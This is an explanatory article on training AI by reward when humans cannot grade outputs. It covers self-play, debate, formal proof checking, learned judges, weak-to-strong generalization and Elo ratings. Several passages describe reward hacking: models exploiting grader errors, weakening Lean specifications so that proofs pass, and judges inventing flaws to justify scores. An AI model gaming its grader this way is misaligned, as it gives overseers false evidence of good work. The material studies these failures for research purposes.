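# Competition as a training signal for AI systems whose outputs humans cannot grade

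## The argument that only competition can train AI past human judgment

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use it after a first stage of training on text, to teach skills such as mathematics and programming. The method can only be as good as the grading. A chess program can learn from the result of every game because the rules determine who won. Research plans and long legal analyses have no such rules to determine their quality, and the people who grade them may be unable to tell good work from excellent work once it is better than they could produce themselves.

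To get past this limit, some researchers have turned to competition, letting AI systems play or argue against each other and rewarding the winner. The most ambitious version of this idea is that only competition will work.

### How a grade changes a model

Researchers call the model under training a policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reward is the number a grader gives an answer. The grader may be a judge (a person or another model whose verdict sets the reward) or a verifier (a mechanical check of correctness, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). The model may take thousands of steps before it produces a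 solution. The grader scores that solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step.

What matters in the score is how it differs from other scores. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes this easy to see. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each answer:

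$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 10, 8, 8 and 6, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If a grader gives all four the same score, whether 10 or 3, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change, even if one answer was far better than the rest.

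This is no quirk of GRPO. In the simplest form of reward training, each answer $y$ pushes the policy $\pi$ by its reward times $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, the direction that makes $y$ more likely. If every answer earns the same reward $c$, the average push is

$$c \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Single updates still jostle the model, but in no consistent direction.

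Equal grades are common in practice. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a verifier that marked answers right or wrong, and found that 28 to 45 percent of training batches produced no usable signal. Across 245 training runs, the rate of such batches early in training accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the size of the update scales with the spread of the rewards, so a model learns most from prompts that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. In the mathematics experiments, the verifier still worked properly, but the problems were too easy or too hard for the model, and a better choice of problems would restore the spread. But when a grader can no longer follow the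 answers, harder problems only make them more difficult to follow.

Such a grader may also keep giving different grades for bad reasons. If longer or more confident answers happen to score higher, the policy learns to write that way. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the grader instead of doing the task better. It is arguably the more dangerous failure, because the rewards keep rising and training looks healthy.

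### The argument in numbered premises

Step by step, the case for competition goes like this:

1. A policy improves through reward only while some signal separates its better outputs from its worse ones.
2. An absolute grader, which scores one output at a time against a fixed standard, stops separating them once the outputs exceed what it can evaluate.
3. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps separating them.
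4. No other signal does.
5. Therefore only competition can keep improving AI systems past human judgment.

Premise 1 follows from the arithmetic above and is about as secure as anything in the field, but it is specifically about training by reward. Models can also learn by imitating examples, which takes no grader. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) states the limit of that method in explaining why the company had trained a video-game bot against itself, saying that supervised systems can only be as good as their training data.

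For premise 2, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for people to do and to judge. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot do others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can judge the result. The hardest tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided, so human grades become unreliable. Model judges have the same problem. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) states the premise almost word for word for a judge that stays fixed during training: once the policy has exhausted the distinctions the judge can draw, further training yields no signal.

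Premise 2 is much weaker for verifiers. A proof checker can check a proof it could not find, so it can correctly grade a model that surpasses every mathematician. How far the premise holds therefore depends on how much valuable work a mechanical check or a physical measurement can grade.

Simple mathematics supports premise 3. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the policy wins with probability $p$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 against an equal opponent ($p = 0.5$) but only about 0.1 against one the policy beats 99 times in 100. An opponent that stays about as strong as the policy keeps the standard deviation near its maximum, however strong both become. The best evidence comes from games with fixed rules, where programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman play by playing against themselves. But a large spread in wins and losses only helps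 if winning requires something worth learning. *Neural MMO* (2019) makes this point about simulated worlds full of competing agents: competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself."

Because premise 4 contains the word "only", a single counterexample would refute it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) is close to one. In that system, a model proposes programming problems and tries to solve them in Rust, and a formal verifier checks whether each solution is correct. The model improved steadily without human supervision. The paper calls this self-play, a term for training a model against current or earlier copies of itself, but the verifier's result does not depend on an opponent's performance.

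J-Zero challenges the premise differently, by letting the judge improve too. Chu and colleagues start a Challenger and a Solver from the same language model. The Challenger earns reward for tasks on which the Solver scores badly, and the Solver earns reward for good answers. After each round, they retrain the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. A Solver's answer ranks above a Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer. An answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while comparable systems got worse after two, and it beat them by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without checkable answers. So a system can keep improving for longer when its judge also learns. However, the main experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose work people can still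 grade, and the rankings depend on the assumption that subtasks help. It is still unknown whether the method would work beyond human ability.

Research on oversight without an opponent also bears on premise 4. So do experiments that compare debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, with consultancy, in which one system argues alone.

### Three meanings of "relative"

"Relative" grading can refer to at least three different procedures, and the argument has a different result for each. The common summary of the argument, that relative grades can still train an AI after absolute grades no longer can, doesn't distinguish between them.

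In its most modest sense, relative evaluation means subtracting a group's average score from each score, so that 6, 7 and 8 become −1, 0 and 1. Researchers sometimes call this a zero-sum constraint because the results always add up to zero, but it is not a zero-sum game, in which each player gains exactly what the other loses and acts to cause that loss. The grader scores each answer alone before the average is subtracted, so the subtraction removes none of the grader's limits. If the scale stops at 10 and three answers deserve 10, 12 and 15, all of them receive 10, and the differences from the average are all 0. In this sense, "only relative evaluation works" is close to a truism about reward training and gives no reason to prefer competition.

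In pairwise judging, a judge sees two answers side by side and names the better one. This can help with answers that are hard to grade, since a reader may be unsure whether an essay deserves a 7 or an 8 and still be confident that it is better than another. But the judge has to perceive the difference. Most people shown two proofs they can't follow would guess or go by style. The ceiling that Chu and colleagues describe applies to this kind of judge, one that has learned preferences between answers. On this reading, premise 3 is that judges can still compare answers that they can no longer grade. That is plausible up to a point, but nothing in the argument shows that it holds without limit.

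When opponents act on each other, each changes the task the other faces. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a solitary version of the board game Go. One player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The measure of success, territory, is much the same in both versions.

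Premise 3 is most convincing here, but the contest still needs a way to decide the winner. In Go, the rules decide. If two models each write an essay and a judge picks one, neither model has acted on the other, so the procedure is pairwise judging even if the models are called opponents. Irving and colleagues designed debate to address this problem. Each system attacks the other's claims until the dispute reaches a point that the judge can settle, much as a novice can count the score at the end of a game between masters. Whether that works with real judges is an empirical question.

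The slogan is persuasive because it shifts between these meanings. Competition seems unavoidable because of the arithmetic of averages and powerful because of the record of Go, but the applications people care about mostly use pairwise judging, which has neither advantage. A consistent version would claim only that interacting opponents can supply a signal past human ability where the rules, or a judge, can still determine who won.

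### Who has made the case for competition

The best-known statements of the case do not go as far as premise 4. They are mostly about where a learner's next challenge should come from, and include little about who could grade the result.

Sutskever made an early version of this argument in an email of 12 June 2017 to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, and Elon Musk. OpenAI (2024) published it on 13 December 2024, in reply to a filing in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most tasks), Sutskever wrote that agents placed together always face exactly the right level of challenge, whatever their ability. He argued that children find each other's company challenging, and that a group of superintelligences would too. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play was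 to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". He also valued getting "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. He called self-play "a key path" and did not claim that it was the only one.

Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues published a version of the idea in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They set simulated bodies against each other in simple physical contests, and the agents learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents. They attributed this to difficulty, since opponents at an agent's own level always provide a suitably hard challenge. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) raises a similar concern about the supply of challenges for language models, arguing that the number and sophistication of human-written prompts limit what these models can learn.

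Leibo and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, named this shortage the "problem problem" because researchers have to build ever more environments by hand and cannot keep up. They propose the autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises on its own as learners adapt to one another. When one player in a zero-sum game changes strategy, the other's best reply changes too, and learning that reply sets the first player a new problem. They present this as a hypothesis about what "sometimes" happens. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the players can cycle through the same strategies forever, and a learner that forgets its old strategies can lose to opponents it once beat. They argue that cooperation can also produce autocurricula, since groups that try to cooperate must deal with free riders, then with the burden of policing them, and each solution brings a new problem. They write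 that autocurricula will "perhaps not" generate enough variety.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a stronger claim about a broader property. A system is open-ended for some observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after seeing the first $t$. Novelty means that, for any fixed $t$, a harder-to-predict product always lies further ahead:

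$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that a longer history always helps:

$$\forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Random static on a television fails the novelty test, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about it, while jumping between unrelated channels fails the learnability test.

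Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, but they do not say that it must be competitive. In their view, models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended. They consider AlphaGo, the Go program, open-ended but narrow, and doubt that self-play like AlphaGo's could discover new science by itself. Interaction between several agents is part of one of the four routes they describe; the other three are self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary search. Their definition is also awkward for training past human judgment. It requires a system's outputs to be learnable to an observer, so once people can no longer understand those outputs, the system is no longer open-ended from their point of view, even if its agents keep competing.

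By November 2025 Sutskever had moved to a narrower position. Patel asked why nobody had publicly shown self-play working with language models. Sutskever replied that self-play had been attractive because it creates models from computing power alone, without data. But he said its older form, in which agents compete directly, was "too narrow" because it was good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills. He thought self-play had "found a home" in related adversarial methods: debate, prover-verifier setups, and model judges with an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work. He added that competition might also push agents to try different approaches to the same problem. In that answer, he did not repeat the claim that competition makes intelligence grow without bound.

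## Absolute checks that still work beyond human ability

Premise 2 does not hold everywhere, because for many problems grading an answer takes far less ability than producing it. On those problems, a grader can stay useful long after the policy has surpassed it.

### Finding an answer and checking it

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split a 270-digit number into its two prime factors. The number, RSA-896, belongs to a series of public challenges, and it matters because a common form of encryption is safe only while such factors are hard to find. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one such processor would do in 30 years.

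Checking the factorization of RSA-896 takes one multiplication. Each factor has 135 digits, so the schoolbook method needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. A person can easily check the last three digits by hand. The factors that Weis (2026) printed in *RSA-896* end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. The full multiplication would be just as conclusive if the factors had come from a lucky guess or from a system that nobody understood.

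Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate a computer can check that quickly, no matter how long it takes to find. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and $k$?" is in NP because the factor is the certificate. So is "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most $n$ lines?"

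Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of that conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, still used P ≠ NP as the standard for a very hard theorem. Training doesn't depend on how the P versus NP question is resolved, because it only needs tasks where checking an answer takes much less computation in practice than finding one. Some questions seem to lie outside NP. For example, there is no known short certificate that a chess move is the best one available. Irving and colleagues designed debate with such questions in mind.

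### Formal proofs

Proof assistants make mathematical proofs just as easy to check. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, a user writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. In *Prediction*, a blog post on the future of formal verification, Kleppmann (2025) points out that this suits language models well because if a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

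A proof checker can also verify proofs that are too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n > 2$. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. A sceptic of the Lean proof only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

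OpenAI's theorem on the Fourier transform shows more exactly what such a proof certifies. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method since 1965 has needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the usual theoretical model, about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations are enough and no method can do substantially better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the formal statement as short and readable. Within a day a blogger had rebuilt the proof on one Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added axioms. The checker rejected a version that changed the exponent of the logarithm from 1/2 to 1/3.

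The proof certifies the number of operations, which doesn't guarantee faster software. Maier explains that the model leaves out the time spent moving data and using memory, which dominates the running time of real programs. The possible gain is also modest. With a million samples, the new method would replace a factor of roughly 20 with one of roughly 4.5, so even an ideal program would be at most four to five times faster.

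Formal checking also covers only what someone has formalized. OpenAI's Lean files leave out one consequence of the theorem, about multiplying polynomials. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists well over 100 papers from the company's October release and marks the results that have Lean proofs. Many results don't have one, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

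The kernel's verdict is a good reward because persuasive writing can't improve it, but it is sparse. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of proving a theorem, 16 attempts in a group will all fail about 98% of the time, and every attempt then gets an advantage of zero. Splitting the proof into intermediate theorems helps because the checker can grade each one separately. A model can also invent problems at its own level and have the checker grade the solutions, as in *Propose, Solve, Verify*.

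### Software tests

A test suite is a weaker check that is much easier to write. It runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In fuzzing, a common variant, a tool generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Either way, a pass certifies only the inputs tried. There are more than $10^{240}$ possible files of just 100 bytes, so trying them all is impossible.

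A proof can cover every input to a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 entry points that no input under 64 megabytes could make the program crash or misuse memory in a modelled computing environment. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) put the total at about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

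A program that never crashes can still be wrong. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could pass all of these proofs. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning that the software runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools can detect. It describes four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best. But a model that reports a possible logic bug is judging what the programmers intended, so its report is not an absolute check.

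### When the specification is wrong

A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement, and the mistake can be hard to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One version is correct. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false. The third swaps two phrases, so that instead of requiring one point at least as high as all the others, it requires only that each point have some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and a prover could prove the third without anyone noticing that it is not the intended theorem.

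Models make such mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean, and some of these mistakes hide errors in the original. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) call one type "silent correction", in which a false step becomes a true formal statement. They gave a translation model the false step "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$". The right answer is 45, because $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. *LeanSide* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that its translation had mishandled 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%), which are the steps a checker is supposed to catch.

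Reward training could make this worse. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of fixing the bug. Writing for a company that sells formal verification, they argue that the difficulty has moved from proving to specifying. Many experts can check the short statement of a famous theorem once, but the specification for ordinary software may be long and depend on decisions that nobody has written down.

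### Measurements and forecasts

When an output can't be proved correct, a physical measurement may be enough to grade it. If a model proposes a new battery, engineers can build it and count how many charges it survives, even if they can't explain why it works. This grade is absolute and isn't limited by human ability, but it holds only for the quantity measured, under the conditions of the test.

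The other limit is time. Suppose training needs 100,000 graded attempts and each experiment takes a week. A thousand laboratories running continuously would still need almost two years. Computer simulations are quicker, but the policy can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in the simulation.

A grader can also score forecasts without understanding how the forecaster reached them. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 90, 70 and 20 percent, and only the first two happen. Its scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.047. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

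The best strategy under this score is to be honest. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A forecaster better than any human would therefore still earn a better score, with no opponent involved.

But luck obscures small differences between forecasters. Suppose many independent events each have an 80 percent chance of happening, and one model forecasts 80 percent while another forecasts 70. The first has an expected advantage of 0.01 per question, but the advantage on any one question varies with a standard deviation of 0.08. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 250 questions. If the second model forecasts 75 percent instead, this takes about 1,000 questions. The signal therefore weakens as forecasts approach the true probabilities, though it never disappears. It can also be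 slow to arrive, since a question about 2035 can't be scored until then.

### A learned grader for proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel can't check. DeepSeek trained a model to grade such proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this model a verifier, but it is a judge, since it can be mistaken. Experts first scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The model then learned to list each proof's problems and predict the expert's score $s$. Its reward for a prediction $s'$ was $1 - |s' - s|$.

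The model could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing problems to explain it. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model, which checked whether the problems the first model listed were real and whether they justified its score. They multiplied the first model's reward by the second's grade. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

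They then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score counted for 76 percent of the model's reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24 percent. The model could therefore earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly explained what was wrong, and nothing if it called the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with more computation. The judge analysed each proof many times, and the second model checked every problem the judge reported. If the second model confirmed none of them, the proof received a 1. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

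This is strong evidence against premise 4. Each proof received an absolute grade, no model gained from another's failure, and the grader improved along with the policy. How far the method can go depends on why the judge misses errors. If each analysis has an independent 5 percent chance of spotting a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 4 percent of the time. But more analyses won't help if the judge can't recognize that kind of flaw at all. The experiment can't show which kind of miss is more common beyond human ability, because human experts set the original standard and could still grade the final proofs.

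### Contradictions and weak supervisors

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed finding a model's mistakes by checking its answers against each other, since people often know how two answers must be related even when they can't judge either one. In the tests, a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which records can't do. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record.

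When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever the model's ability. For forecasts, we can even calculate the loss in accuracy before the outcome is known. A model that gives rain a 60 percent chance and no rain a 60 percent chance will have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the two questions, whatever the weather. Giving each a 50 percent chance would have earned a better score, 0.25. But a model rewarded only for consistency could learn to answer 50 percent to every such pair, which is consistent but useless, so these checks are better for exposing errors than for teaching a model to be right.

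Weak-to-strong generalization takes the opposite approach and trains on grades that everyone knows to be flawed. The hope is that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so that a weak supervisor only has to bring it out. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they measured how much of the distance to a strong model trained on correct answers the student had covered:

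$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the strong model trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student recovered roughly that share. It recovered nearly 80 percent when training also reinforced the student's own confident answers, but only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This last result is discouraging because preferences are the usual source of reward when no mechanical check exists.

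*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes later work as mainly about when the student beats its supervisor and by how much. One result has a simple geometric form. Let $t$ be the true answers, $w$ the supervisor's and $s$ the student's. Suppose that the truth is among the sets of answers the student could learn, that any mixture of two learnable sets is also learnable, and that training finds the learnable set closest to $w$. Then

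$$\|t - s\|^2 \le \|t - w\|^2 - \|s - w\|^2.$$

The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the squared disagreement between them. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.10 and the squared disagreement is 0.04, the student's squared error is at most 0.06. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to models that output probabilities, and explains that the advantage can vanish if the supervisor isn't fairly good to begin with, or if training goes on so long that the student learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. In the second case, the disagreement shrinks towards zero, and so does the guaranteed improvement. A very capable model may be especially good at learning the mistakes its human graders make.

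### What remains of the "only" claim

Some work can't be checked mechanically. Nobody can write a formal specification for a wise strategy or a good essay, and a research plan's success may take years to become clear, if it ever does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe is full of such "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Researchers can't directly measure whether a system has the intended goals, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. If they misjudge what the results imply, they may release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error, and feedback from the real outcome would come too late to help.

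Translating mathematics into Lean lets researchers compare checkable and uncheckable quality in the same outputs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. Lean can check whether a translation is well-formed but not whether it means the same as the original, so two language models judged the meaning. The researchers' own agent produced well-formed translations for 87.2 percent of the statements, but translations that also passed the judges for only 57.7 percent. Access to Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in producing well-formed translations, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed on meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite a similar gap in formal descriptions of real software, where leading models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46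 percent on matching the code.

Newer models do much better. One of the two judges accepted 83 percent of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, against 21 percent for the older GPT-5.2 working in a single attempt. Models can therefore improve at a task that has no mechanical check, but a person or a model has to judge the results.

Premise 2 therefore holds for work that nobody can specify, measure or wait to see resolved. It fails for formally stated mathematics, much of programming, and any experiment or forecast with a timely result. Premise 4 is weaker, because even without a mechanical check, a learned judge can give useful absolute grades and a student can surpass its supervisor. The defensible version of the "only" claim is that training on open-ended work past human ability requires some way to make a limited judge more reliable, and competition is one candidate.

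## What Elo ratings and win rates measure

Competition gives a learner only wins and losses, and turning them into a measure of ability takes some mathematics. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observe in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that once self-play has taken game-playing agents far beyond human performance, the only real way to evaluate them is against each other. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Public leaderboards now use the same mathematics to rank language models.

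### From wins to ratings

The mathematics starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $\gamma$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

The rating model works like a lottery in which each player holds $\gamma$ tickets and one draw decides the match. A player with three times as many tickets as the opponent wins three matches in four.

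Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, with $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma_A$ gives the Elo formula:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$E_A$ is player A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 gives $1/(1+0.1) \approx 0.91$, and a lead of 1,200 gives $1/(1+0.001) \approx 0.999$. The number 400 is a convention that makes every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten.

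After a match, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a constant such as 32. With $K = 32$, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing. The favourite is predicted to win ten times for every loss, so when results match the predictions, these changes cancel out on average and the ratings settle.

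The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 1,600 means nothing until we know who else is in the pool. We cannot compare ratings between two groups of players who have never met, directly or through common opponents.

Elo ratings have no upper bound, while win rates stop at 100 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent against the same opponent adds less than one percentage point to the win rate but about 400 points to the rating. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with chess in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Engines may keep gaining rating as developers spend more on computing, but a budget smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the win rate against people has no room to rise. Ratings can still level off in some simple board games as programs get more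 time to think, because perfect play cannot be improved.

### When a match is informative

If A wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. The same quantity determines how much a small improvement raises the win rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dR_A} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\, p(1-p)$$

A learner that gains 10 Elo points wins about 1.4 percentage points more often against an equal opponent. The increase is about 0.5 percentage points against an opponent 400 points weaker, and about 0.006 percentage points against one 1,200 points weaker. A fixed opponent therefore provides less and less training signal as the learner pulls ahead. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) derives the same result for neural networks, showing that if Elo's model holds, the gradient vanishes once the learner is far stronger than its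 opponent. An opponent that is far too strong is just as useless, because the Elo formula is symmetric.

The variance also determines how many matches it takes to measure a gap. After $n$ matches, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $174/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ points.

| True gap | Stronger player's win rate | Variance of one result | Matches needed for a standard error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
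| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | about 300 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | about 410 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.08 | about 910 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.001 | about 76,000 |

Lopsided matches also waste effort in language-model benchmarks. To save money, many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, and have another model judge which answer is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't show how the other models compared with each other. The best anchors were middling models, which produced rankings close to those from comparing every model with every other.

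Learning requires high variance in match results, which evenly matched opponents provide, but it also requires a judge whose verdicts depend on which answer is better. A judge who tosses a coin produces a variance of 0.25, and the policy learns nothing from it. Suppose a judge sees which answer is better 20 percent of the time and guesses otherwise. Between near-equal players the variance stays at 0.25, but an improvement moves the win rate only a fifth as much as it would if the judge always saw the better answer, so measuring the same gap takes 25 times as many matches.

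Matching opponents evenly also hides progress. In self-play the two sides are copies of the same model, so the win rate stays near 50 percent whether the model is improving quickly, standing still or getting worse. To see progress, developers have to save old copies and play the new model against them. If each version beats the one before it 76 percent of the time, ten such improvements add up to a gain of 2,000 Elo points. The Elo formula then predicts that the last version will lose to the first about once in 100,000 matches, but this assumes that the gaps between successive versions can be added together.

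### When the gaps don't add up

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of $400 \log_{10}(0.7/0.3)$, or about 147 points. A learner that starts out playing like A can gain 147 points each time it switches strategy, first to C's, then to B's, then back to A's. These gains add up to 441 points, which implies a win rate of about 93 percent against the starting version, but the two are identical and would each win half their matches.

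The mistake comes from rating each version only against its predecessor. If all three strategies play each other equally often, they receive the same rating, which removes the false progress. But Elo then predicts a 50 percent chance of winning in every match, which is wrong for every pair.

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the exact condition for ratings to work. For any three players, the log-odds around the triangle must add up to zero:

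$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. In the example, the sum converts to the 441 Elo points of false progress.

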